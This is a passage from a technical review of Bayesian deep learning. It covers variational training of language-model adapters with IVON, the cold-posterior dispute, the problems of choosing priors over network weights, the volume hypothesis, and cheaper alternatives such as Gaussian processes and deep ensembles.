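| BLoB | 10 draws | 78.4% | 5.4 | 0.52 |
| Laplace, Kronecker-factored | Linearised model | 79.2% | 8.2 | 0.55 |
| Laplace, diagonal | Linearised model | 76.4% | 19.9 | 0.69 |

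IVON was the most accurate, but BLoB and the Kronecker-factored Laplace approximation were better calibrated when they used their full distributions. The diagonal Laplace approximation did worse than ordinary training on both accuracy and calibration, so dropping the dependencies between weights hurt its performance.

IVON was as accurate with only the mean as with ten draws. The gain in accuracy therefore came from training with noise and from a step Cong and colleagues added afterwards, which sets the 10% of adapter weights with the largest variance to zero. Averaging over draws improved only the predicted probabilities.

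The extra computation was small. In each training step, the forward and backward passes took 167 milliseconds, drawing the weights took 1.0 and the update took 0.5. Linearised Laplace is harder to apply to language models. It replaces the network with a linear approximation around the trained weights, which requires the derivative of every output with respect to every adapter weight. For an adapter with a million weights and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, that is 128 billion numbers for each predicted token.

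Draws from the distribution helped more when Cong and colleagues generated many answers to each problem. They trained adapters for a Qwen model on school-level maths problems and took a majority vote over 512 answers. Accuracy was 3.7 points higher than with AdamW when the answers came from 64 draws of the adapter instead of a single one.

Draws can also help a model decide when not to answer. Wieczorek and colleagues trained models to answer questions about images and took 64 draws per question. They subtracted the standard deviation of the answer's probability from its average, and had the model abstain when the result was low. This worked better than using the average alone when errors were heavily penalized, but it takes 64 predictions per question.

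The most recent extension is to reinforcement learning, in which a language model attempts a problem many times, a checker marks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. If the attempts at a problem all succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from that problem. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych, 2026) proposes adding IVON's noise to the weights to make the attempts more varied.

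The experiments used two models with seven billion weights, about 17,000 maths problems and 16 attempts per problem. In the best version, four perturbed copies of the model each made four attempts. The average score on six maths benchmarks rose from 42.99 to 44.04 for one model and from 45.37 to 46.88 for the other, with standard errors of about 0.5 and 0.4. On programming problems, the first model's score rose from 13.77 to 15.17. Training took about 1.5 times as long, because the software has to keep loading new copies of the weights.

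Here IVON mainly provides useful noise. The training signal is a reward, so there is no ordinary likelihood and no posterior in the sense of Bayes' rule. Venkatkrishna and colleagues chose λ by trial, using 10⁹ for one model and 10¹⁰ for the other. Counting each problem as one example would give a λ of about 17,000, and the noise would be about 240 times wider for the first model and 770 times wider for the second. Counting tokens as examples would make the difference smaller. Training collapsed in the best version when λ was 10⁸.

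The widths also changed little during fine-tuning. Before reinforcement learning, the models went through two epochs of ordinary fine-tuning with IVON on about two million examples. Afterwards, fewer than 8% of the curvature estimates differed from their common starting value by more than a tenth. Starting reinforcement learning from these estimates worked no better than starting from a constant. Updating the estimates during reinforcement learning did seem to matter, since fixed noise of a similar size did worse than no noise.

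### A failure on a small network

Herbrich and colleagues found that IVON can be unreliable on a very small problem. They used a network with 83 weights to learn a curve from 200 examples, and tried IVON with a grid of learning rates and other settings. They then ran the best setting on 20 new data sets for 500 epochs. Fourteen runs diverged and produced no usable posterior. On the other six, the median loss outside the training range was 2.11, compared with 0.79 for their own method across all 20.

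That method, DMA, is an alternative to IVON. It passes bell curves forwards and backwards through the network instead of following gradients, but like IVON, it ends with an independent bell curve for each weight. On one data set where Herbrich and colleagues showed both methods' predictions, IVON did better outside the training range, with a loss of −0.40 against DMA's 0.54.

The failures are limited evidence against IVON. The chosen setting had a learning rate of 0.6, near the top of the range, and Herbrich and colleagues do not report how often gentler settings diverged on the new data. The setting also updated the curvature so slowly that the starting value still had a weight of 95% in the running average after 500 steps. Their paper gives inconsistent sizes for the grid. It also describes IVON as averaging squared gradients, which is Adam's rule, so they may not have tested the published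 algorithm.

The instability is still plausible. A single draw gives a very noisy curvature estimate, such as 66 or −54 for a true value of 6, and Herbrich and colleagues attribute the divergence to this noise. The finding also matters because it is the only test here by people outside the IVON group. All the successful studies share at least one author with the original IVON paper.

### Whether the result is close to the posterior

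Unlike in the early 2010s, engineers can now use a variational objective to train networks with hundreds of millions of weights, and adapters for larger ones, with about as much computation as ordinary training. This shows that the optimiser scales, but gives little evidence of how closely the learned distribution matches the posterior.

Better accuracy is weak evidence that the simpler distribution matches the posterior, since IVON's adapters kept their advantage when Cong and colleagues made predictions using only the mean. Better calibration is stronger evidence that the distribution's widths are useful, but useful widths can still differ from the posterior's. Users also change λ to suit the task. A value above n makes the target distribution narrower than Bayes' rule prescribes, which can stabilise training.

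The objective exceeds −log p(D) by exactly the divergence between q and the posterior, so we need the evidence p(D) to calculate that divergence. We can compute the evidence for the coin, and it shows that the maximum likelihood answer is 0.39 nats from the posterior. For a neural network, computing the evidence is impractical. A lower objective then shows that one approximation is closer to the posterior than another with the same prior and data, but not how close either one is.

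Checking an approximate posterior directly requires reliable posterior samples for comparison, such as those from the long HMC runs by Izmailov and colleagues. Gillis and Trappenberg take those runs as confirmation that approximations needing little computation often differ substantially from the reference samples. But the runs used small networks, and nobody has produced comparable samples for the 125-million-weight GPT-2, so the accuracy of IVON's posterior at that size is unknown.

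## Why it is hard to put prior knowledge into weights

Even if we could compute an exact posterior over a billion weights in a second, an engineer would still have to supply the prior, and the posterior would depend on it.

People have good priors for some quantities. Suppose earlier drugs of a certain type lowered blood pressure by 8 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4 across drugs. A small trial of a new drug of this type finds a drop of 20 points, with a standard error of 6. Bayes' rule combines the two into an estimate of 11.7 points with a standard deviation of 3.3. A doctor who finds this too cautious can argue that the 8 or the 4 is wrong and cite other drugs. A prior on a coin's bias is just as easy to argue about, since most coins are close to fair.

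A single weight in the middle of an image classifier with 11 million weights multiplies the output of one unit on its way to another. Even an expert on the images, such as a radiologist, has no view on whether that weight should be 0.3 or −0.3. Training the network again from a different random start will give the weight a different value, and the network will work about as well. In practice, engineers give every weight the same prior, a bell curve centered on zero.

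### A single weight has no fixed meaning

Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, start from a very small example. The network has one input x, one output and M hidden units that simply pass on what they receive. If a is the weight into a unit and b the weight out of it, then

output = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_M·b_M) × x

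This network computes a straight line through the origin, however many hidden units it has, so its slope determines it completely. With one hidden unit, the slope is ab, so a slope of 6 can come from a = 2 and b = 3, a = 1 and b = 6, a = 0.01 and b = 600, or a = −2 and b = −3. Someone who knows for certain that the slope is 6 therefore knows nothing about a except that it is not zero.

The translation also fails in the other direction, because a prior meant to express mild ignorance about the weights can imply a definite belief about the slope. If a and b each have a standard bell curve as their prior, the slope's distribution has a sharp spike at zero and long tails. It falls within 0.1 of zero 22% of the time, compared with 8% for a bell curve with the same standard deviation.

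The same prior gives very different probabilities to weights that compute the same function. The pair (1, 6) has a sum of squares of 37, while the balanced pair (2.45, 2.45) has 12, so the bell curves make the balanced pair about 270,000 times as probable. A prior unaffected by such rescaling would have to be proportional to 1/(a·b), and its total probability would be infinite.

Flipping the signs of both weights leaves the slope unchanged, so under any symmetric prior the posterior average of a is exactly zero, no matter how much data we collect. A network built from the average weights would therefore output zero for every input.

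Most of this also applies to practical networks. The most common hidden unit, the ReLU, leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so doubling all the weights into it and halving all the weights out of it does not change the network's function.

### Hidden units can change places

Suppose a chemist believes that a molecule's activity depends on a ring structure and a chlorine atom. The chemist could write a prior in which hidden unit 1 detects rings and unit 2 detects chlorine. But hidden units can be reordered without changing the network's output, so both arrangements fit any data equally well.

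The chemist can arbitrarily choose which unit should detect rings, but the prior then penalizes a good solution if training happens to put the ring detector in another unit, such as unit 57. Alternatively, the chemist can give every unit the same prior. The belief that some unit detects rings can then be expressed only as a pattern among each unit's weights, and the usual independent Gaussian priors leave such patterns out.

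Chemists seldom have beliefs this specific anyway. Finding useful intermediate features is the main reason to use a neural network in the first place.

### Beliefs are about functions

People know a lot about how outputs should relate to inputs. Similar molecules usually have similar activity, and a mirrored photograph of a cat still shows a cat. To turn such a belief into a prior over weights, an engineer would need to know which weight settings compute functions with that property. Nobody can describe those settings for a network of useful size.

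It is much easier to draw weights from a prior and look at the resulting functions than to find a prior over weights that expresses what we know about the function. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) drew weights this way in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, using ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, with a standard normal prior on every weight. They ran each random network on the CIFAR-10 training photographs, which fall into ten classes. A network typically gave high probability to the same few classes for every photograph, but averaged over 100 random networks, the ten classes were about equally likely.

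This prior favors neither cats nor ships overall, but it strongly favors networks that label almost every photograph a cat or almost every photograph a ship, which doesn't match what anyone believes about photographs. Wenzel and colleagues tried scaling the bell curves by the rule engineers use to set starting weights, and the random networks were just as lopsided.

### What bell curves imply in a very wide network

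In one case mathematicians can work out exactly what a prior on weights implies about functions. Neal's thesis considered a network with a single layer of H hidden units, whose output is

f(x) = v₁h₁(x) + v₂h₂(x) + … + v_H·h_H(x)

Here h₁(x) is the output of the first hidden unit and v₁ is the weight on it. Suppose each unit's output is 1 or −1. If every v has a standard deviation of 1, a network with H = 10,000 hidden units produces outputs with a standard deviation of 100, and adding units increases that standard deviation. To keep the prior over functions stable, the variance of each v has to shrink in proportion to 1/H. *Compromise-free Bayesian neural networks* (2020) applies this rule to its priors.

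With that scaling, the output is a sum of many small independent terms. By the central limit theorem, it follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), whatever finite-variance distribution the engineer chose for v. The outputs at any group of inputs together follow a multivariate Gaussian, which makes the distribution over functions a Gaussian process. Its covariance function, k(x, x′), gives the covariance between the outputs at any two inputs, and here it equals the prior average of h(x) × h(x′).

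Gaussian processes are convenient because a formula gives the exact posterior when the noise is Gaussian. But the kernel k is fixed before anyone sees the data. In an ordinary network, training changes the hidden units until some respond to edges or rings. In an infinitely wide network, each unit contributes so little that the data hardly affect it, and its incoming weights keep their prior distribution. Neal concluded that such units do not represent hidden features. An infinitely wide network with several outputs would also learn nothing about one output from data on another, although the outputs share hidden units.

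Neal's solution was a prior with heavy tails. With Gaussian priors and 10,000 hidden units, each unit's contribution has a standard deviation of 0.01, so a contribution larger than 1 would be 100 standard deviations out. A Cauchy distribution has tails so heavy that its variance is infinite, and the central limit theorem does not apply. If we scale it by 1/H, where H is the number of hidden units, we expect 0.64 units to contribute more than 1 and about six to contribute more than 0.1, whether the network has a thousand units or a billion. A few units can then matter individually and represent features, but the formula for the posterior no longer applies.

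The infinite-width limit describes real networks only roughly, because they have finite width. When Kobialka and colleagues sampled finite networks with Gaussian priors, they found complex correlations between weights and no sign that the posterior was independent of the data.

### The cold-posterior dispute

In 2020, Wenzel and colleagues found evidence that something in the standard Bayesian recipe was hurting predictions. They sampled the posterior of ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 1,500 epochs with a mini-batch Langevin method and averaged the predictions of 27 networks. The averaged predictions were correct on 88.2% of test images, compared with 92.2% for a single network trained in the ordinary way for 200 epochs.

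They then sampled from a sharper distribution, in which a number T, the temperature, controls the sharpness:

p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) × p(w)]^(1/T)

Bayes' rule corresponds to a temperature of T = 1. Setting T to 0.1 is like counting every example ten times and narrowing the prior to match. For ResNet-20, temperatures below 0.1 improved predictions considerably, and averaging predictions over the posterior then beat the ordinary network, even at T = 0.0001. Wenzel and colleagues called this the cold posterior effect.

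This is a serious problem for the theory, because if the likelihood and the prior are right, no other way of using the data predicts better on average than T = 1. Wenzel and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data they generated from the prior. On real data, they found no published work in which a deep Bayesian network did well at T = 1. Several groups had quietly used lower temperatures, in one case because of a programming mistake.

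The evidence suggested that a bad sampler did not cause the effect. The mini-batch sampler agreed closely with exact Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on networks small enough for both. The effect remained when the batch size changed and when the results were extrapolated to an infinite number of samples. Making the bell-curve prior wider or narrower did not help either, and larger fully connected networks needed even lower temperatures. Wenzel and colleagues suspected the prior but did not confirm that it was the cause.

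Izmailov and colleagues instead traced most of the effect on images to data augmentation, the practice of training on randomly flipped and shifted copies of each picture. When they reran Wenzel's code without augmentation, the effect disappeared. Wenzel and colleagues had already come close to this result. Without augmentation or batch normalisation, a technique that makes an image's output depend on the others in its batch, their network reached 87.1% accuracy at T = 1 and 87.8% at the best temperature, with almost identical losses.

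Intuitively, a thousand photographs with all their flipped and shifted copies contain more information than the photographs alone. The likelihood is still weighted as only a thousand examples, so the posterior is too wide, and lowering the temperature narrows it.

Augmentation cannot fully explain the cold posterior effect. Both papers also tested models on judging film reviews, without augmentation, and their results disagree. Wenzel and colleagues got the best predictions at temperatures between 0.01 and 0.2. Izmailov and colleagues, using long Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs, tried temperatures from 0.03 to 10 and found T = 1 best for accuracy and loss. Their sampler was more accurate and their prior was narrower, and neither paper shows which difference mattered. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) reports that another group built a proper likelihood that includes augmentation and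 still found the effect.

Later work by Sommer and Rügamer attributes much of the cold posterior effect to augmentation and to the choice of likelihood in classification, rather than treating it as a sign that the posterior is the wrong target. Nearly all the labels in a data set like CIFAR-10 are correct, because people checked them, but the usual model does not account for this. Suppose one network gives the right label a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.90. At T = 1, each example multiplies the odds in favor of the more confident network by 1.1. At T = 0.1, the factor is 2.6. Lowering the temperature is therefore a crude way of building the reliability of the labels into the model.

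The dispute also shows that engineers can express prior knowledge through data augmentation. Mirroring a photograph and keeping its label encodes the fact that a mirrored cat is still a cat. This takes one line of code, whereas nobody knows how to write the same fact as a distribution over 270,000 weights. Without augmentation, even the very large sampling runs by Izmailov and colleagues reached only 89.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 92.2% for Wenzel's single augmented network, although the two set-ups differ in other ways.

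### In defence of plain bell curves

Izmailov and colleagues found that changing the default prior usually changed the results little, which suggests that default priors are not badly wrong. They varied the prior variance from 1/40 to 1 on images and from 1/160 to 1 on film reviews. Very narrow priors gave worse results, but performance was similar over a wide range, and every width they tried beat ordinary training without augmentation. The shape of the prior also had little effect. On film reviews, accuracy was 86.6% with a Gaussian prior, 86.3% with a mixture of two Gaussians and 86.9% with the heavier-tailed logistic distribution. The chains were short, with 40 to 80 samples, so small differences mean little.

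Their tentative explanation is that once the prior is wide, nearly every network in the average is overconfident, and widening the prior further makes no difference. The average can still be well calibrated because the overconfident networks disagree with one another.

Sommer and Rügamer call simple independent priors a reasonable choice for Bayesian deep learning. They point to several recent papers that got excellent results with plain Gaussian priors, and note that ordinary training starts from independent random weights without trouble.

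Kobialka and colleagues offer a theory of why Gaussian priors behave well in networks with more units than they need. Flipping signs or reordering units leaves a Gaussian prior unchanged if it is the same for every weight. The prior breaks the rescaling symmetry, but only by favouring balanced weights. In the linear example, adding hidden units spreads the slope over more pairs of weights. If the slope is 1, the covariance between the two weights of a unit is 1 with one unit and 0.01 with 100. Each weight's posterior then becomes more like its prior, which Kobialka and colleagues call prior conformity.

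Sampling is easier in larger networks because the separate posterior peaks that trap a sampler in a small network merge. Kobialka and colleagues checked this on small tasks with up to 10 million posterior samples from 10,000 chains, and found that the quality of the predictions levelled off after 10 to 20 chains. Much of their theory covers only fully connected ReLU networks, and part of it applies only to the region around the smallest weights that fit the data.

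All this is good evidence that plain bell-curve priors do little harm on familiar data, but weaker evidence about unfamiliar data, where people most want error bars. Suppose we add a second input to the one-weight molecule model, equal to 1 if the molecule contains fluorine, and no training molecule does. The weight on that input never affects the likelihood, so its posterior is the same as its prior. The prior alone therefore determines how uncertain the model is about the effect of fluorine. Doubling the width of the prior doubles that uncertainty, and we could not find the right width by testing on molecules without fluorine. A large network has a great many directions in weight space that the training data do not constrain. Izmailov and colleagues measured the effect of prior width only on test data from the same source as the training data.

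### Attempts to supply a better prior

Since prior beliefs concern functions, the obvious fix is to put the prior on functions directly. An engineer who expects a smooth curve can choose a Gaussian process prior that produces smooth curves, then fit a network by variational inference. But the objective contains the KL divergence from the network's distribution over functions to the prior, and this divergence can be infinite.

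In the model with one weight and output w·x, the output at x = 2 is always exactly twice the output at x = 1. A smooth random curve drawn from the prior has zero probability of meeting this condition, so the model puts all its probability on functions to which the prior gives none. Suppose w has a standard normal distribution, and the prior gives the two outputs standard deviations of 1 and 2 and a correlation of 0.9. If we add noise with standard deviation 0.1 to the model's second output, the KL divergence of the model from the prior is 1.7 nats. It rises to 6.3 nats with noise of 0.001 and 13.2 with noise of 0.000001, and it is infinite without noise.

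Networks with many weights have the same problem, because once there are more inputs than weights, the possible outputs form a lower-dimensional surface in the space of all outputs. An engineer can add noise and measure the divergence at a selected set of inputs, but then the result depends on the noise and the selection. The prior on functions is also hard to choose. Smoothness is easy to specify for a curve in one variable, but it is much less clear what distribution over functions from images to labels a radiologist should write down.

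Prior knowledge can also come from a pretrained model. By Bayes' rule, the posterior after one data set is the correct prior for the next, so an engineer could treat a model trained on a huge collection of text or images as the prior for a small specialised task. Sommer and Rügamer mention this idea but set it aside as a different problem from training a Bayesian network.

Pretraining yields one setting of the weights, but Bayesian updating on new data requires the whole posterior from the earlier data. After seven heads in ten flips, the three possible biases of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 have probabilities 0.02, 0.30 and 0.68. If the next ten flips give three heads, the correct probabilities become 0.13, 0.74 and 0.13, so a fair coin is most likely. Someone who kept only the best setting, 0.7, would start the second round with all the probability there, and no later flips could change it. Engineers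 can reduce this problem by using a bell curve around the pretrained weights as the prior, but they have to guess how wide it should be in each direction. The first data set also needed a prior, so pretraining doesn't remove the need to choose one.

In *Learning the prior*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2020) made a more radical proposal, which replaces weights with language. He pointed out that ordinary training already has an implicit prior. It may favour the network with the smallest weights, or the one that gradient descent finds most easily. Neither criterion leads to beliefs close to those a sensible person would form after studying the same data. Christiano considered this a safety problem because a network can then generalise to new situations in ways nobody wants.

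In the proposal, a hypothesis is a text Z, perhaps a few pages of background assumptions, forecasting rules and estimates. People judge how plausible Z is in itself. They also predict the answer y to each question x on the assumption that Z is true, and a network f learns to imitate those predictions. The computer then searches for the text with the highest score:

score(Z) = log Prior(Z) + sum over the data of log f(y | x, Z)

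This is MAP estimation with a text in place of the weights. For example, suppose one text states that a coin is fair, another states that it lands heads 70% of the time, and people give them prior probabilities of 99% and 1%. The second text's log prior is 4.6 nats lower than the first's. After 7 heads in 10 flips, its log likelihood is only 0.8 nats higher, so MAP estimation still selects the first text. After 70 heads in 100 flips, its log likelihood is 8.2 nats higher, so MAP estimation selects the second.

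Here the prior is about things that people understand, but the search is much harder because gradient descent can adjust weights smoothly, while there is no comparably efficient way to search over texts. Christiano listed this as a main problem. Another is that the forecasts would be only as good as a person could make after reading Z, and worse than those of someone who had spent years practising on the data.

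To go further, Christiano suggested letting AI systems help with the judgements, for example by having two of them debate a question in front of a person. Z could then grow to the size of a library, with another network representing text too long to write out. Christiano was less optimistic in later comments on the post, writing that Z would probably have to look a lot like an ordinary network's weights to match that network, and that the whole scheme might be "just a reframing of the original problem". Neither the post nor the discussion reports an experiment.

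### The architecture as the prior

Izmailov and colleagues argue, however, that the important prior is the one over functions, not the one over weights. The weight prior and the architecture together determine the prior over functions, and in their view the architecture contributes more.

Convolution is the clearest case of building prior knowledge into a network's architecture. A small convolutional layer for 28 × 28 images might slide six filters of nine weights each across the image, for a total of 54 weights. A fully connected layer with the same inputs and outputs has 3.7 million. The convolutional layer is a special case of the fully connected one, with most weights set to zero and the rest forced to share 54 values. These constraints express a very strong prior that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. An engineer can impose this prior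 by choosing a type of layer, without knowing what value any weight should have. No type of layer expresses more specific facts, such as the toxicity of one family of drugs.

Even without convolution, random networks tend to compute simple functions. If ordinary training mostly inherits this tendency, then maximum likelihood gets much of the benefit of a prior without anyone writing one down. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested this idea in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). In each experiment they trained between 10,000 and a million networks from different random starts, stopping each one as soon as it classified all the training examples correctly. All the tasks had two classes, so they could identify each network's function by the string of zeros and ones it produced on a fixed set of test inputs. They counted how often each string appeared.

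Mingard and colleagues compared this probability with the Bayesian posterior probability of the same string, which is the share of random networks that produce it, among those that fit all the training data. They could not compute the posterior probability by guessing weights at random, so they estimated it with the Gaussian process that describes very wide networks. The two probabilities agreed closely for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, on images, film reviews and radar data, and for several variants of gradient descent. They agreed even though the posterior probabilities of functions that fit the training data ranged over hundreds of orders of magnitude. Mingard and colleagues concluded that architecture is the main reason trained networks generalise, and that the optimiser and batch size make smaller differences.

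This evidence comes from wide networks, and the Gaussian process is the limit in which hidden units learn no features. Close agreement is most likely where feature learning matters least, so the result may not carry over to large language models, whose hidden units do learn features.

### The volume hypothesis

Chiang and colleagues concluded from their guessing experiments that good solutions take up more volume than bad ones, and called this the volume hypothesis. If they are right, a training method that lands almost anywhere in the low-loss region will probably land on a good solution.

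Scherlis and Belrose distinguish a strong and a weak claim about training. The strong claim is that training draws a sample from the Bayesian posterior, which they think is probably false for real networks. Langevin dynamics would do this in principle, but only after unrealistically long runs. Ordinary gradient descent has a further problem: within a valley that is steep in some directions and flat in others, it does not settle at each point as often as the posterior prescribes. The weak claim, which they find reasonable, is that training ends up in each valley with probability proportional to the valley's prior probability, though its position within the valley may be off.

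Whether the volume hypothesis holds can depend on the shape of the network. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies matrix factorisation, in which a model fills in the missing entries of a table by writing the table as a product of several matrices, each acting as a layer. The paper proves that the hypothesis holds when there are many layers relative to their width, and fails when the layers are wide relative to their number. Neal's limit may explain why width is a problem. In a product of very wide random matrices, the entries of the table become almost independent, so weights that fit the known entries usually get the missing ones wrong.

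Experiments have also produced conflicting results. Peleg and Hein found that randomly guessing weights did worse than gradient descent, but they could use at most a few dozen training images. In 2026 Yang and colleagues estimated volumes in weight space on larger data sets, using methods from molecular physics. In many of their models, typical low-loss weight settings did at least as well on new data as those found by carefully optimised training.

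Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suspected in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that the amount of data explained the difference. They used networks whose weights can only be 1 or −1. Their base network has 75,958 weights, so there are about 10²²⁸⁶⁶ possible networks. They wanted to find out how accuracy on new images is distributed among the networks that fit all the training images.

They used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a random walk that flips a few weights at a time. The algorithm keeps an estimate of how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy, and raises that estimate at every visit. The walk is less likely to move to combinations with high estimates, which pushes it towards rare ones. Once it visits all the combinations about equally often, the estimates give the relative number of networks with each combination. The runs with 300 and 600 training images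 took 11 to 27 days each.

The table gives the base network's test accuracy on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). The third column is the accuracy of a typical random network that fits all the training images.

| Data | Training images | Random fit | Gradient descent, all images per step | Gradient descent, mini-batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
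| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

Gradient descent's lead shrinks as the data grow. On MNIST, it fell from 30.2 percentage points to 13.5 when each step used all the images. Wider and deeper networks showed the same trend, with a few exceptions. Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture increasingly determines the result as data accumulate. Mini-batch noise does not seem to cause this lead, since gradient descent usually did better on all the images than on mini-batches.

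Measuring the gap in percentage points may overstate how fast it closes. With 30 training examples, the random fit made 1.7 times as many errors on MNIST as gradient descent on all the images, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many. On Fashion-MNIST the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The largest training set is also only a hundredth of the full MNIST collection, and Pakman and colleagues caution that networks with two-valued weights differ from the usual kind.

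These figures are for single networks. A Bayesian model average would combine many of the random fits, and it would probably be more accurate than a typical one because their errors differ. Pakman and colleagues did not measure this average, so their experiment does not show whether Bayesian averaging with the architecture's prior would still do worse than gradient descent.

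## The trade-off between expressive models and computable uncertainty

An engineer who needs reliable error bars can start from a simpler model than a neural network. Some simpler models have an exact formula for the posterior, and several compromises lie between these and a large network. Models closer to a large network can represent more complicated patterns, but their error bars are harder to compute or check.

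### Linear regression

Bayesian linear regression, with bell-curve noise and a bell-curve prior on its d weights, has a posterior that is also a bell curve. Two formulas describe it:

covariance = (XᵀX / σ² + I / s²)⁻¹
mean = covariance × Xᵀy / σ²

Here X is the table of inputs with one row per example, y is the list of outputs, and σ and s are the standard deviations of the noise and the prior. I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

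Suppose there is one weight, σ and s are both 1, and the data are outputs of 2 at x = 1 and 3 at x = 2. The posterior has a mean of 1.33 and a standard deviation of 0.41. At x = 3 the model predicts 4, with a standard deviation of 1.2 from uncertainty about the weight. At x = 30 it predicts 40, with a standard deviation of 12. The error bars widen away from the data, and computing them requires no sampling.

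Each of the n examples adds d² products to the table XᵀX, where d is the number of inputs. Inverting the resulting d × d matrix takes about d³ operations, so the total is about nd² + d³. Because the table is a running sum, a computer can read each example once and then discard it. A billion examples with 1,000 inputs take about 10¹⁵ operations, or about ten seconds on a chip that performs 10¹⁴ per second, plus the time to read the data.

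A weighted sum, however, can represent only straight-line relationships. Suppose the data follow the sine curve between −π and π from Valdenegro-Toro's lecture notes, with 1,000 evenly spread points, and the engineer sets σ to 0.44 to match the scatter around the best line. The posterior settles on a slope of about 0.30. At x = π, the error bar for the height of the line is 0.02, but the line is 0.95 too high. The calculation is exact, but it covers only the uncertainty about which straight line fits best, not the error from fitting a straight line to a curve.

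An engineer can add columns to X, such as squares and products of the inputs, and the formulas still hold. With 100 inputs, the products of up to three inputs make about 177,000 columns, and the d × d table takes 250 gigabytes. Products of up to four inputs make 4.6 million columns and a table of about 170 terabytes. The engineer also has to choose the columns before knowing which ones will be useful, whereas a neural network learns its own from the data.

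### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process does without a list of columns. The engineer instead chooses the covariance function k directly. Let K be the n × n table of covariances between the training examples, and let k* be the list of covariances between a new input x′ and each training example. The prediction at x′ is then a bell curve with

mean = k*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y
variance = k(x′, x′) − k*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k*

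A Gaussian process with the kernel k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2) makes nearby outputs similar. Given a single observation of 1 at x = 0 with a noise variance of 0.01, it predicts 0.60 at x = 1, with a standard deviation of 0.80. At x = 5 it predicts 0 with a standard deviation of 1, which is the prior. With enough data, it can follow almost any smooth curve, including the sine, and its error bars widen again where the data stop.

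The matrix to invert has one row and one column for each of the n examples, and the standard method takes about n³/3 operations. The table below assumes eight bytes per number.

| Examples | Size of the n × n table | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.8 gigabytes | 3 × 10¹¹ |
| 1 million | 8 terabytes | 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| 1 billion | 8 exabytes | 3 × 10²⁶ |

With a million examples, a chip that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about an hour, but the computation needs 8 terabytes of memory, far more than one chip can hold. With a billion examples, even a supercomputer that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second would need about ten years. A common shortcut summarises the data by m representative points, which reduces the number of operations to about nm². The posterior is then approximate, and a thousand points can miss much of the fine detail in a billion examples.

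The covariance function is largely fixed in advance, which also limits what the model can learn. If k compares two photographs pixel by pixel, moving a cat ten pixels to the left changes most of the pixels, so the model treats the two pictures as almost unrelated. Both exact formulas also depend on bell-curve noise. If the outputs are class labels, such as active and inactive, neither model has an exact formula, and engineers use approximations such as Laplace's.

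### Networks that are Bayesian only in part

A neural network can supply the input features for linear regression. The engineer trains the network in the ordinary way, treats the outputs of its last hidden layer as fixed inputs, and applies Bayesian linear regression to the final layer. With 1,000 units in the last hidden layer and a million examples, this adds about 10¹² operations, which is tiny compared with training.

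Even this much uncertainty corrects serious overconfidence. In the one-weight molecule model, the peak weight of 0.71 gives a molecule with x = 100 a probability of being active that is indistinguishable from 1. Under the Laplace approximation, 17% of the bell curve lies below zero, where the prediction reverses. Averaging over the curve gives a probability of 83%, which is the most the model will predict for any larger x. Gillis and Trappenberg credit a 2020 paper on Bayesian last layers with fixing this overconfidence in ReLU networks far from their data.

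The last-layer method's error bars leave out uncertainty about the frozen layers. Suppose a hidden unit's output for a new input is 2, and the final weight on it has a posterior mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The method predicts 2, give or take 0.2. If other networks that fit the data equally well would give that unit an output of 2, give or take 1, then the right error bar is about 1.0, five times as wide. The last-layer calculation can't reveal this difference. If a classifier of cats and dogs relies on the shape of the ears, a fox may produce the same hidden outputs as a cat and so get the same prediction with the same narrow error bar.

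An engineer can instead fit a full posterior over a subnetwork, a small share of the weights chosen from anywhere in the network. A Gaussian over 10,000 weights with all their covariances needs about 50 million numbers, or 200 megabytes at four bytes each. This method keeps the dependencies among the chosen weights, which most variational methods drop by using independent Gaussians, but it treats the remaining weights as if they were known exactly.

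Fitting a posterior only to an adapter relies on the same assumption about the frozen model beneath it. Suppose a hospital trains an adapter on its own discharge letters and fits a posterior to it with IVON or a Laplace method. Models drawn from this posterior will differ in how they phrase a letter or which details they include. If the frozen weights encode a mistake about two drugs, and the letters never mention those drugs together, every draw is likely to repeat the mistake. The posterior describes what the model could have learned from the letters, which is useful when there are few of them, but it reflects little about how well the pre-training data supported what the model learned before.

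### Deep ensembles

To keep uncertainty about every layer, an engineer can train a deep ensemble of k complete networks. This needs no new algorithm, and k computers can train the networks in parallel. Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the gold standard for uncertainty. In their comparison of methods, the strongest uncertainty estimates come only from several complete networks in different low-loss regions.

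Averaging networks' predictions helps because the log-loss of the averaged prediction can never exceed the average of the networks' log-losses. Suppose two networks assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 to the right answer. Their log-losses are 0.11 and 1.20, which average 0.65. The averaged prediction assigns the right answer a probability of 0.6, for a log-loss of 0.51. The gain grows as the networks disagree more.

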